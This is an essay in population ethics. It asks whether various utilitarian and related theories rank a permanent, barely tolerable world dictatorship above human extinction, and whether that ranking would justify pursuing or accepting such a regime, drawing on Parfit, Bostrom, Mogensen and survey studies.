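# Utilitarianism and the choice between a slightly better bad future and extinction

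## What is being compared, and what does utilitarianism add?

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge acts by their effects on welfare and count everybody's welfare equally. In the classical version, people should bring about the greatest total welfare. Philosophers who apply utilitarianism to the distant future have written a great deal about preventing human extinction. A related problem concerns futures in which humanity survives but remains in a bad condition permanently, for instance under a dictatorship that never ends. Such a future may be slightly better than no future at all. Whether utilitarians have to rank it that way and whether the ranking would give anyone a reason to bring such a future about are separate questions.

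The comparison is between human extinction, in which everyone alive dies and nobody comes after them, and a world dictatorship with no rivals and no prospect of falling. The dictator's subjects work, eat and obey, and their lives are barely worth living. "Barely worth living" is a technical term. Derek Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* illustrates it with a life containing only muzak and potatoes, and Parfit (1984) describes a very long life with nothing bad in it and a few small pleasures each day. A utilitarian who adds up lives counts an enormous number of small positive amounts under the dictator and nothing after extinction, so the dictatorship ranks higher. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from that ranking to the advice that somebody should help the dictator into power.

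The case is hypothetical, but people have estimated the probability of something similar. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduces, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% probability to a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more, and he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports this as a 5% risk of perpetual totalitarianism and judges that risk to be much lower, because most long-lived regimes would still end at some point. They disagree partly because Caplan's figure includes regimes that eventually end. Even a thousand years, though very long for the people living through it, is short on the timescale relevant here.

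### Extinction, lock-in and dystopia

Extinction means the end of humanity with no successors whose lives have value. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that if our descendants evolved into a different species or moved to other planets, nothing important need be lost. She settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The word "premature" is included because humanity will eventually end for physical reasons, and an end after billions of good years is not a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions.

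A lock-in is an event after which certain values, institutions or holders of power become effectively permanent (wording follows MacAskill and Assadi, 2026, *Beyond Existential Risk*). A lasting dystopia is a locked-in future far worse than the one humanity could have had. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes it as a world with civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value. A regime can count as permanent here even if it could be overthrown. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord's test is whether entering the regime closed off almost all of humanity's potential. If a tyranny ends and leaves every chance of success open, he counts it as a dark age, however long it lasted. Caplan's thousand-year government could be either a lasting dystopia or a dark age.

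Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by whether the people who live in them want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody does. The EA Forum's entry borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which two rules require everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and to unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the rules, which endure because nobody can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, such as the world of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want it. A desired dystopia has the support of most of its inhabitants but is still a disaster. The entry's example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a flourishing civilisation of digital minds in which no one is conscious any longer.

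This typology classifies dystopias by consent, so it does not by itself determine which ones are better than extinction. On a theory that counts only conscious welfare, the unconscious civilisation is worth as much as an empty planet, and the world of electric shocks may well be worth less. On enforced dystopias, MacAskill and Assadi observe that a permanent world dictator could produce a society anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. Because the phrase "stable dictatorship" leaves the value of the outcome almost entirely open, the opening case had to stipulate how the subjects' lives go.

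Extinction and lasting dystopia are both existential catastrophes. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to bring about "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is the event that such a risk threatens. Besides extinction, he distinguishes permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches the highest attainable level of technology; flawed realization, in which it reaches that level but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed"; and subsequent ruination, in which a good start goes permanently wrong. A world dictatorship that froze technical progress would count as stagnation, while one that perfected its technology and used it badly would count as flawed realization.

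Bostrom treats these failures as comparably serious and does not rank them against each other. He also denies that an existential catastrophe is bad by definition, writing that one could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. So a person can agree that a permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe and still think it better than extinction. 80,000 Hours, however, suggests that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse.

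### Parfit's three outcomes

In a well-known passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* explains why extinction should count as such a large loss by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought each outcome worse than the one before. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. He argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% would prevent nearly all of civilised history.

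Bostrom calculates that a billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years would come to about 10^16 lives of normal length. If the survivors of the lesser war rebuild, its roughly eight billion dead amount to less than a millionth of that figure. The point is about proportion, and neither author means that eight billion deaths are a small matter. Philosophers have also reached the same verdict for other reasons, several of which Thorstad lists in *High risk, low reward*: extinction would leave human projects forever unfinished, and it would end every culture and family, as well as art and science.

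Parfit's reason depends on what the survivors' descendants go on to do. Suppose the 1% recover, only to fall under our dictator for good. Their survival then leads to a billion years of muzak and potatoes, so the difference in value between the war that kills 99% and the war that kills everyone is smaller. We can also add a fourth outcome to Parfit's list, in which there is no war and nobody dies, but the dictatorship takes over. This outcome involves no more deaths than peace, but the value of its whole future may be close to that of extinction. Anyone who accepts Parfit's reasoning about extinction has therefore accepted most of the case for regarding a lasting dystopia as nearly as great a loss.

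### Three parts of utilitarianism

Classical utilitarianism combines a theory of value, a rule for handling uncertainty and a rule of action. Each plays a different role in the dictatorship case, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

The theory of value is an axiology, an account of which outcomes are better than others. Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* describes the total view, on which one state of affairs is better than another exactly when it contains more happiness, and what each person contributes does not depend on how anyone else fares. The dictator's ten-billionth subject therefore adds as much as the first. Bostrom uses a simplified, related view, on which lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. That last assumption matters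 most in our case, since almost everyone who will live under the dictator has yet to be born. Philosophers disagree widely about it in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different people in them.

An axiology ranks outcomes, but people choose between acts whose outcomes they cannot foresee. Utilitarians usually compare acts by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Large stakes can then outweigh small chances. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, because a hundred-millionth of 10^16 lives is 10^8 lives. His calculation treats every existential catastrophe as a total loss, which is a reasonable simplification for showing that catastrophes matter but doesn't help in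 choosing between two of them.

The rule of action is to maximise, which means choosing the available act with the greatest expected value. Without this rule, utilitarianism ranks outcomes but does not prescribe any act. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) separates ranking outcomes from deciding what to do. He assumes that facts about what is better have some bearing on what we ought to do, and allows that other things may too. Someone who thinks that rights or consent limit what we may do for the sake of good results can accept every utilitarian ranking in this field and still reject the rule to maximise.

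### A scale for the three futures

It helps to put numbers on the outcomes. Let extinction be 0 and let the good future, the valuable long-term future that both catastrophes would forfeit, be 1. The lasting dystopia then has some value d:

d = (value of dystopia − value of extinction) ÷ (value of good future − value of extinction)

The dystopia is better than extinction if d is positive and worse if d is negative. A dystopia with a d of 0.01 preserves one hundredth of the value extinction would destroy. An act that is equally likely to lead to the dystopia or to extinction has an expected value of d/2.

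Setting extinction at zero is a convention, like setting zero Celsius at the freezing point of water. It does not mean that extinction is neutral or that the deaths involved do not matter. Greaves equates the value of humanity's future with the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because that amount is a difference between two outcomes, she points out, we can speak of losing half or a hundredth of it without a privileged zero. The scale does require that the good future be better than extinction, which some philosophers deny. Mogensen cites David Benatar's claim that it would be better if there were no more people, and on this view the scale would have to run the other way.

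Individual lives also have a zero, the level at which a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. On the total view the two zeros coincide, since a future without people contains no welfare to add. On other theories they can differ, so a world full of lives slightly above zero may rank below an empty one.

Some models fix d in advance. In the simplest one Thorstad discusses, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of catastrophe, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, or four centuries' worth at a risk of 20%. Thorstad describes these assumptions as restrictive. The third is decisive here, because a model in which nothing of value follows a catastrophe cannot represent the difference between a bad survival and extinction.

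### "Marginally better" and "pursue"

The claim that a dystopia is marginally better than extinction can mean that each life in it has welfare slightly above zero, that its total welfare is slightly above zero, or that its advantage over extinction is small compared with the good future's. Writers who switch between these meanings will disagree without noticing why.

Suppose the dictatorship contains Bostrom's 10^16 lives, each worth 1 unit of welfare, while a life in the good future would be worth 100. Each person under the dictatorship is only just better off than someone whose life is not worth living, but the total is still large, at 10^16 units, or as much as 10^14 lives in the good future. If the good future has the same number of people, d is 0.01. But Bostrom also gives 10^34 life-years as a lower bound on what biological humans could have if they spread beyond the Earth. If the good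 future is that large, and a life lasts a century, d falls to 10^-18, even though the dictatorship is unchanged.

The measures can diverge in other ways. A regime might give half of its subjects very good lives and the other half lives so miserable that they almost cancel out the good ones. The total is then slightly better than nothing, although no one's life is close to neutral and half of the people would have been better off never existing. In another world, everyone enjoys the standard of living of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, forever. Most of us would be glad to have that. The EA Forum's entry notes that a classical utilitarian may still have to call its permanent entrenchment a dystopia, since worlds optimised for positive experience would contain so much more. This is far from the ordinary meaning of "dystopia". Although d is tiny in this case, every life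 is good and the world clearly ranks above extinction.

"Pursue" also needs a careful definition. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless people hand permanent power to the one man who controls the rockets. The only outcomes left are extinction and his dictatorship, so pursuing the dictatorship just means accepting it. A maximising utilitarian accepts it whenever d is above 0, however slightly. Bostrom's remark about a beneficial catastrophe describes this situation, and the word "certainly" in it is essential because the worse outcome would otherwise have been certain to happen.

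Keeping the dictatorship as a fallback is a different policy. People who adopt it still aim at the good future, but they arrange matters so that if they fail, they live under a dictator rather than die. For example, they might draft emergency powers that take effect only when everything else has failed. Ranking the dictatorship above extinction is a reason to favour such an arrangement, but the arrangement may also be dangerous, because powers meant as a last resort can be used earlier. Caplan had a similar worry. He argued that people who turn to world government as protection against global catastrophes could easily be paving the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat.

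Finally, someone might adopt the dictatorship as a goal and work to install it while other futures are still possible. They would then have to compare it not only with extinction but also with whatever chance of the good future remained before the dictator took over. On the scale above, even a small chance of 1 can be worth more than the certainty of d.

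## When is a lasting dystopia better than extinction?

The answer depends on the theory of value. To see how much, we can apply different theories to the same dystopia. Suppose the dictatorship governs ten billion people at a time for a million years, and each person lives for a hundred years, which makes 10^14 lives in total. Each life contains 10 units of happiness and 9 of suffering, so its lifetime welfare is +1. Suppose also that extinction would be instant and painless.

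Mogensen asks whether human survival is desirable at all. He surveys most of the relevant theories because he thinks it hard to be confident in any one of them. The table shows what they imply about the dictatorship. In it, w is a person's lifetime welfare and n is the number of people. The averages assume that 10^11 people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 5. Only the row on people now alive counts the years they have left.

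| Theory | Quantity compared | Dystopia | Extinction | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Sum of w | +10^14 | 0 | Dystopia |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, level 2 | Sum of (w − 2) | −10^14 | 0 | Extinction |
| Critical range, 0 to 2 | Sum of (w − c) for every c in the range | −10^14 to +10^14 | 0 | Neither |
| Average utilitarianism | Sum of w ÷ n, past lives included | About 1.004 | 5 | Extinction |
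| Variable value theory | Average × a function of n | Depends on the function | Depends on the function | Either |
| Negative utilitarianism | Sum of suffering, to be minimised | 9 × 10^14 | 0 | Extinction |
| Only people who exist anyway | Sum of w over the years left to people now alive | About +5 × 10^9 | 0 | Dystopia, barely |

### Adding up welfare

Total utilitarians rank outcomes by total welfare, w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. They can therefore explain simply why extinction would be worse than the deaths involved. They also don't need to know anything about people whom a choice cannot affect. On this view, the dictatorship is better than extinction by 10^14 units.

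The same addition leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Suppose a paradise of ten billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 100, lasts ten thousand years. It contains 10^12 lives and 10^14 units of welfare, the same total welfare as a million years of the dictatorship. A totalist therefore has to prefer a million years of the dictatorship to nine thousand years of the paradise. Many people, including Parfit, find this very hard to accept.

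Totalists can answer that the conclusion follows from steps that look harmless. The argument starts with a thousand years of the paradise, which is 10^11 lives at 100. It then adds 10^14 people at +1 who live somewhere else and take nothing from anybody. It is hard to see how this makes things worse. The average is now about 1.1. The next step brings everyone to exactly 1.2, which raises the total and removes all the inequality. The principle that such a change is an improvement is called non-anti-egalitarianism, and few people want to deny it. But then a huge population at 1.2 is at least as good as the paradise. Anyone who still prefers the paradise must say that adding people with worthwhile lives can make an outcome worse, that making everyone equal while raising the total can make it worse, or that "at least as good as" does not carry over from one step to the next.

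The Repugnant Conclusion matters less to the choice between dystopia and extinction than it first appears, though, because it compares drab lives with excellent ones, and the alternative here is no lives at all. A person can reject it and still think that 10^14 lives at +1 are better than none.

One theory that combines these judgements is lexical total utilitarianism, which Mogensen discusses. It represents welfare as a pair of numbers (a, b), where a measures something like John Stuart Mill's higher pleasures and b the lower ones. A larger a is always better, and b matters only when the values of a are equal. If the dictator's subjects live at (0, 1), their world is better than extinction at (0, 0), but no number of such lives could be as good as one life at (1, 0). On the scale introduced earlier, d would be positive but smaller than any positive fraction. But if a life without freedom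 counts as negative on the higher dimension, say (−1, 20), then no quantity of food and music makes up for it, and extinction is better.

Utilitarians also count animals, whose suffering could easily outweigh a margin of one unit per human life. Mogensen notes that American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. With about 300 million people in the country, that is some 30 birds per person a year, or 3,000 over a hundred-year life. If the dictator's subjects ate as Americans did, an average lifetime welfare of −1/3000 per bird would be enough to cancel the whole value of the regime. The writers Mogensen cites disagree about whether a broiler's life is worth living. People also displace wild animals, and a totalist would need to know whether those animals' lives are good or bad to say whether that is a gain.

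Prioritarians, who give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, agree with totalists as long as every subject is at +1. They disagree about a regime that keeps half its subjects happy at +12 and the other half miserable at −10, although the average is still +1. One prioritarian weighting, f(w) = 1 − e^(−w/10), turns +12 into about 0.70 and −10 into about −1.72. The miserable half then outweighs the happy half, so the regime ranks below extinction.

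### Setting a higher bar

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount c, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding: (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c). Adding a person whose welfare is exactly c leaves the world as good as before. If c is 2, each of the dictator's subjects contributes −1, and the dictatorship has a total value of −10^14.

The main reason for a positive critical level is that it blocks the Repugnant Conclusion without splitting welfare into higher and lower kinds. Lives below that level never add up to anything good, however many there are. A positive level also favours long, unified lives over short ones. If the level is 2, one life at 10 contributes 8, while two half-length lives at 5 contribute 6 in total.

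But critical-level utilitarians must say that some people who are glad to be alive make the world worse by existing. They must even prefer some hells to the dictatorship. Suppose ten billion people at a time live at −50 for ten thousand years. Those 10^12 lives contribute −52 each, for a total of −5.2 × 10^13, which is better than the dictatorship's −10^14. Lowering the critical level makes these problems less severe but brings the view closer to the Repugnant Conclusion, and at any level below 1 the dictatorship is better than extinction. Setting a positive level for humans and a lower one for simpler animals doesn't help either. Mogensen points out that a large enough number of ants would then be better than any population of flourishing people.

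The sign of d depends on whether c is above or below 1, and it is hard to see what would settle c so exactly, so some philosophers prefer a range. On a critical-range view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 2, the dictatorship scores +10^14 at one end and −10^14 at the other, so it is neither better nor worse than extinction. The two are not equally good either, because then any improvement to the dictatorship would make it better than extinction. Raising every subject's welfare from 1 to 1.5 would improve the dictatorship, but the two outcomes would still be incomparable.

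If the dictatorship and extinction are incomparable, making the dictatorship much worse can leave them incomparable. Suppose the dictator comes to power in a way that inflicts ten extra units of suffering on each of ten billion people alive today, a loss of 10^11 units. The dictatorship's score now runs from about −1.001 × 10^14 to +9.99 × 10^13, and it is still incomparable with extinction. The philosopher John Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up bad things and neutralise them. He took it as a reason to reject the idea that adding good lives is neutral. Mogensen reports that many of Broome's respondents instead gave up the assumption that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. Their position is consistent, but it gives someone facing our two outcomes no ranking to act on.

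### Averages

Average utilitarians divide total welfare by the number of people who ever live. If humanity ended now, the average would stay at 5. Under the dictatorship it would be

(5 × 10^11 + 1 × 10^14) ÷ (10^11 + 10^14) ≈ 1.004

so extinction is better, and by a wide margin. This fits the common thought that how well people live matters more than how many of them there are.

This verdict is hard to defend because it depends on people who are already dead. If the first 10^11 people had averaged 0.5 instead of 5, the same dictatorship would raise the average and rank above extinction, even though life under the dictator would be no different. Parfit made this point with a case called Hell Three, in which most people have lives much worse than nothing and any children they had would suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism implies that it would be better to have the children.

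Hell Three may be closer to reality than it sounds. Mogensen explains that when the existing population is large enough, average utilitarianism behaves like a critical-level theory whose critical level is that population's average welfare. Most creatures that have ever felt anything were wild animals. If their lives were on average not worth living, the critical level is below zero, and an average utilitarian who counts them would favour our dictatorship and even some regimes whose subjects would be better off unborn. Most population ethicists treat this as a decisive objection, but the public may be less sure. Mogensen and several colleagues found that people shown concrete examples tended to approve of adding miserable lives when this raised the average. People asked about the principle in the abstract disapproved only mildly, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad and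 4 was neutral.

Variable value theorists try to keep the attractions of both total and average utilitarianism. They multiply average welfare by a function g(n) that rises with population but gradually levels off, so extra people matter a great deal in a small population and hardly at all in a large one. One such function is g(n) = n ÷ (n + K), which levels off later when K is larger. With K at 10^10, extinction scores about 4.5 and the dictatorship about 1.0. With K at 10^12, they score about 0.45 and 0.99. The ranking flips at K = 4 × 10^11. I know of no intuition precise enough to settle whether K should be above or below that number, and the general idea behind the theory does not provide one.

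### Suffering that happiness cannot offset

Every calculation so far has set 10 units of happiness against 9 of suffering. Negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible and give happiness no weight, so they compare 9 × 10^14 units of suffering with none and prefer extinction. They would also prefer extinction to the good future if it contained any suffering, so their verdict has little to do with the dictatorship. Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take the theory seriously, but he finds something compelling in the idea behind it, which he takes from Karl Popper, that suffering calls for a moral response in a way that the mere absence of pleasure does not.

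The standard objection to negative utilitarianism is the world-destruction argument. In 1958 R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone who goes on living will suffer somewhat, so a negative utilitarian has to approve of using it. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own theory that some evils are too great for any good to counterbalance. Mogensen identifies a gap in Smart's version. Killing all humans would leave the animals, whose suffering might even increase, so negative utilitarianism strictly favours ending all sentient life.

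Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism by arguing that total utilitarians can't fairly object to it. If somebody could painlessly kill the dictator's ten billion subjects and replace them with ten billion slightly happier people, total utilitarianism would imply that doing so was right. The same is true in a paradise without suffering, if the replacements would be happier still. Knutsson finds this worse than what negative utilitarianism implies. He considers killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, among the less objectionable kinds of killing, whereas creating extra happiness seems a poor excuse for it. He also rejects the reply that utilitarians should cultivate a settled aversion to killing, because although the aversion might have good results, the theory would still imply that killing was right whenever it was optimal.

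This argument works against a totalist who uses Smart's weapon as a reason to prefer totalism, but not against someone who rejects both theories. Some of the horror also comes from the act of killing rather than the ranking of outcomes. If an asteroid painlessly ended a happy world, nobody would have committed murder, but most people would still say that the outcome was not an improvement.

Knutsson answers more radically by denying that positive welfare exists. When he examines the best moments of his own life, he finds mainly relief and nothing he would place above neutral. If he is right, the 10 units of happiness in our example do not exist, and every subject's life is simply bad. He grants that other people report otherwise and that the dispute may come down to basic judgements about which neither side can say much more. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) instead tries to avoid the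 duty to end all sentient life by basing negative utilitarianism on needs.

Someone who still values happiness can reach a similar verdict. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, Crisp (2021) imagines being able to deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth, and argues that it isn't obvious one should. He borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which one judges an outcome by imagining living through every experience in it. Crisp would not be eager to live through all the pleasures and pains still to come. He then considers an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by as long a period of pleasure as one likes. He thinks it not unreasonable to hold that no amount of good could counterbalance that hour, in which case the best outcome is for the asteroid to hit.

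On a view like this, whether the dictatorship is better than extinction depends on what the 9 units of suffering consist of. If they are boredom and aching backs, the dictatorship may still be better. If they include a single prisoner's hour of torture, it is worse, whatever happens to the other 10^14 people, and dictatorships usually torture people. But the view also implies that a paradise with one such hour in its history is worse than extinction. Another problem is where to draw the line between pains that some good can outweigh and pains that no good can. We can imagine a long series of pains, from electric torture to a faint headache, each very slightly milder than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a pain that no good can outweigh must come right before an almost indistinguishable one that some good can outweigh.

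Crisp suggests that we underrate agony because we are bad at imagining it. He quotes a torture victim who found it impossible to convey the pain, and the writer Harriet Martineau, who could not recall her own pain once it had stopped. He seems right about agony, but someone having an ordinary afternoon may be equally bad at imagining great joy. Crisp claims only that extinction might be good and that philosophers should give the possibility more attention.

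### People who exist anyway

Nearly all of the 10^14 subjects will be born only if humanity survives. Some philosophers hold that we should judge an outcome by how it affects people who will exist whatever we choose, since nobody misses out by never being born. Suppose that ten billion people are alive today, with an average of fifty years left. If they fare like the dictator's later subjects, each gains half a unit of welfare from those years, or 5 × 10^9 units in total. The dictatorship is still better than sudden death, but by only one twenty-thousandth of the totalist's margin. If each person also suffered one extra unit, for instance during the takeover, death would be better for them. If humanity instead died out because people stopped having children, no one would lose any years of life, and those alive now might well prefer that to the dictatorship.

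If a dictator treated everyone alive today generously and tortured everyone born afterwards, a view that counts only existing people would rank his regime above extinction. To avoid this implication, most people who are drawn to the view add an asymmetry, according to which creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one does not make it better.

The asymmetry is hard to explain. If existence can be worse for a person than never existing, it seems that it could also be better, and then happy lives should count too. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's merely possible persons*, note that such comparisons seem to require things to be better or worse for somebody in a world that does not contain them. The philosopher Ingmar Persson accepts this and argues that people who never exist are merely possible beings who can be worse off for it. Bykvist and Campbell reply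 that his argument, as he states it, is invalid and has false premises.

If every subject of the dictatorship is at +1, the asymmetry gives no reason against it. Yet among 10^14 people some would surely be miserable, and critics have argued that anyone who accepts the asymmetry must then prefer extinction, because only the misery counts. Mogensen shows that this does not follow. Suppose that one person lives at 5 in each of three outcomes. In the first, nobody else exists. In the second, two more people live at 1 each, and by the asymmetry this is no worse than the first. In the third, those two people live at −1 and 5. The third outcome is plausibly better than the second, since one person gains 4 and the other loses 2. The first outcome cannot then be better than the third, even though the third contains a life not worth living. So a few miserable subjects need not make the dictatorship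 worse than extinction. But added happy lives can neutralise goods as well as evils, so people who accept the asymmetry will find it difficult to show that a dictatorship, or even a much better future, is preferable to extinction.

David Benatar argues for extinction by applying a similar asymmetry within a single life. On his account, the subject's 9 units of suffering are a disadvantage compared with never existing, while the 10 units of happiness are no advantage, so each subject would have been better off unborn. Mogensen's objection starts from Benatar's concession that a life of mild pleasure without pain, say 1 unit in each of two periods, is neither better nor worse than never existing. A life with 5 units in the first period and −1 in the second seems better than that, so it can hardly be worse than never existing, even though it contains some pain. To resist this objection, Benatar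 would have to deny that pain at one time is ever worth accepting for greater happiness at another.

### Equality, achievement and preservation

The values other than welfare that philosophers cite in favour of survival do not all favour the dictatorship over extinction either. An egalitarian may measure inequality by adding up the gaps between every pair of people. On this measure, each new subject increases inequality, because the subjects are worse off than most people who lived before them. Other egalitarians also count pairs of equals as a positive good. By that standard the dictatorship does very well, because 10^14 people at the same level make about 5 × 10^27 equal pairs.

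Perfectionists value excellence in science, art and other pursuits. Nobody can achieve a negative amount, so if achievements add up, a dictatorship cannot be worse than extinction by this standard. Thomas Hurka finds it more plausible to average them, and a million years of mediocrity would then lower the average. Mogensen compares this to the career of Francis Ford Coppola, which might have been a greater achievement had he retired after *Apocalypse Now*.

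Still others want to preserve humanity because it is valuable in its own right, as one might want to preserve a great painting. This gives them a reason to prefer our dictatorship to extinction without counting lives. Mogensen doubts that the reason would apply to a worse regime. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended this attitude, meant it to cover only things that are valuable on the whole, and humanity might not be if its future held more suffering than happiness.

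### What people judge when asked

Much of this debate rests on what seems hard to accept, so the views of people outside philosophy are relevant. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

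Some participants saw altered versions. One replaced humans with zebras, another replaced death with sterility, and a third reminded people that survivors could recover and have a long future, which extinction would rule out. In the utopia version, humanity went on to live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

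| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 85.7 |
| Zebras | 44.3 | 34.6 | – | – |
| Sterility | 46.6 | 28.8 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Utopia | 76.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 94.6 |

The British sample had 1,251 participants. The researchers replicated the study with 855 Americans and 196 students, and the main pattern held in both samples, although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant among Americans. The last group had only 71 people, recruited through effective altruism and existential-risk networks.

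Parfit was right that most people see the larger gap between peace and mass death. This seems to be partly because they think about the victims and not about the centuries afterwards, since a short reminder that a long future was possible doubled the share who saw the larger gap between mass death and extinction in both public samples. The quality of the future matters as well. The utopia version raised that share well above the reminder alone, though it also promised a long future instead of only calling one possible. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. The same respondents gave lukewarm support to the premise totalists rely on most, that a new happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

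None of the versions described a lasting dystopia. If a utopia makes extinction seem worse, a permanent tyranny should make it seem less bad, but the data cannot show how harsh the tyranny would have to be before people preferred extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. Across three samples, 66% to 70% called it bad, 21% to 27% neither, and 6.5% to 9.1% good. In the earlier American survey, where people could answer only "bad" or "not bad", 78% called it bad. The more recent surveys do not show when people would prefer extinction to a dystopia either, because Coleman and colleagues left respondents to imagine what kind of future extinction would prevent. They also did not repeat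 the comparison between 80% and 100% dead.

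## Does "better than extinction" mean "worth pursuing"?

We cannot decide what to do just by ranking the dictatorship above extinction. A patient who would rather lose a leg than die should not necessarily agree to an amputation, because antibiotics might save both the patient's life and the leg. We also need to know which acts are available and how likely each is to lead to each outcome.

In the asteroid case, the only alternative to extinction was giving the man with the rockets permanent power, so a maximising utilitarian would accept his offer whether d was a half or a billionth. Whether d is positive depends on the theory of value, and most of what follows assumes that it is.

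### Adding a third outcome

Now suppose that engineers beyond the man's reach offer to build rockets of their own. If they succeed, humanity survives without a dictator and goes on to the good future. If they fail, the asteroid kills everyone, because the man's offer will have lapsed by then. Let p be the probability that they succeed. Then

value of settling = d

expected value of holding out = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

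Settling has the higher expected value only if d is greater than p. If d is 0.01, people should hold out whenever the engineers have more than a 1% chance of success. At 2%, holding out has twice the expected value of settling, although it has a 98% chance of ending in extinction.

Many people would take the dictator's offer at those odds, but they cannot consistently do so if they accept both that d is 0.01 and that expected value is the right way to evaluate a gamble with everyone's life. They may think that d is higher, because a life under him is worth more than a hundredth of a life in the good future. Or they may accept that d is 0.01 and reject the use of expected value for such a gamble.

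Some complications of real choices lower the break-even probability further. The man's rockets might miss. If they work only half the time, settling is worth d/2, and a 0.5% chance of the good future matches that. He might also renew his offer at the last minute. If holding out leads to the good future with probability p and to the dictatorship anyway with probability r, its expected value is p + rd, and settling is better only if p is below d(1 − r). If d is 0.01 and r is one half, the break-even probability is again 0.5%.

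### The general case

Few decisions are as stark as accepting or refusing a tyrant's offer. A law, a treaty or a weapons programme usually shifts the probabilities a little. Suppose an act takes a away from the probability of extinction and g away from the probability of the good future, and adds both amounts to the probability of the dystopia. Extinction contributes nothing to expected value, so losing a of it costs nothing. Losing g of the good future costs g. The extra dystopia is worth d(a + g). The act's gain is therefore

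d(a + g) − g = d·a − (1 − d)·g

Here d·a is the gain from replacing extinction with a dystopia, and (1 − d)·g is the loss from replacing the good future with a dystopia. The act is worth doing only if a/g is greater than (1 − d)/d. The choice between settling and holding out is the special case where a = 1 − p and g = p, and the formula reduces to d − p.

The table shows how quickly the tradeoff worsens as d falls. The last column gives the largest drop in the probability of a good future that would be worth accepting to reduce extinction risk by 20 percentage points.

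| d | Points of extinction risk the act must remove for each point of the good future lost | Largest acceptable loss for 20 points of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 1 | 20 points |
| 0.1 | More than 9 | 2.2 points |
| 0.01 | More than 99 | 0.2 points |
| 0.001 | More than 999 | 0.02 points |

Emergency powers that take effect only when everything else has failed are the most favourable case for the dystopia. If they never operate earlier, g is zero and the gain is d·a, which is positive for any positive d. But the margin for error is very small. Suppose the powers would reduce extinction risk by 5 percentage points and d is 0.01. They stop being worthwhile if they reduce the probability of the good future by more than about 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in two thousand. Whoever drafts them would have to be that sure that no ambitious official will use them in an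 ordinary crisis.

If d is negative, no act of this kind can raise expected value. The term d·a is then a loss too, and because 1 − d is greater than 1, each percentage point of probability moved from the good future to the dystopia loses more than that point was worth. At d = −0.01, for example, moving probability from extinction to the dystopia makes things worse even if the probability of the good future doesn't change.

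Anyone who uses this formula to reject the dictator must also be willing to run very large risks of extinction to stop him. Suppose he is about to take over, and a revolt would reduce the probability of his rule by 10 points. Some of those points would go to the good future and the rest to extinction, perhaps because he has nuclear weapons. With d at 0.01, the revolt has positive expected value if more than 0.1 of the 10 points go to the good future.

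### Huge totals and small fractions
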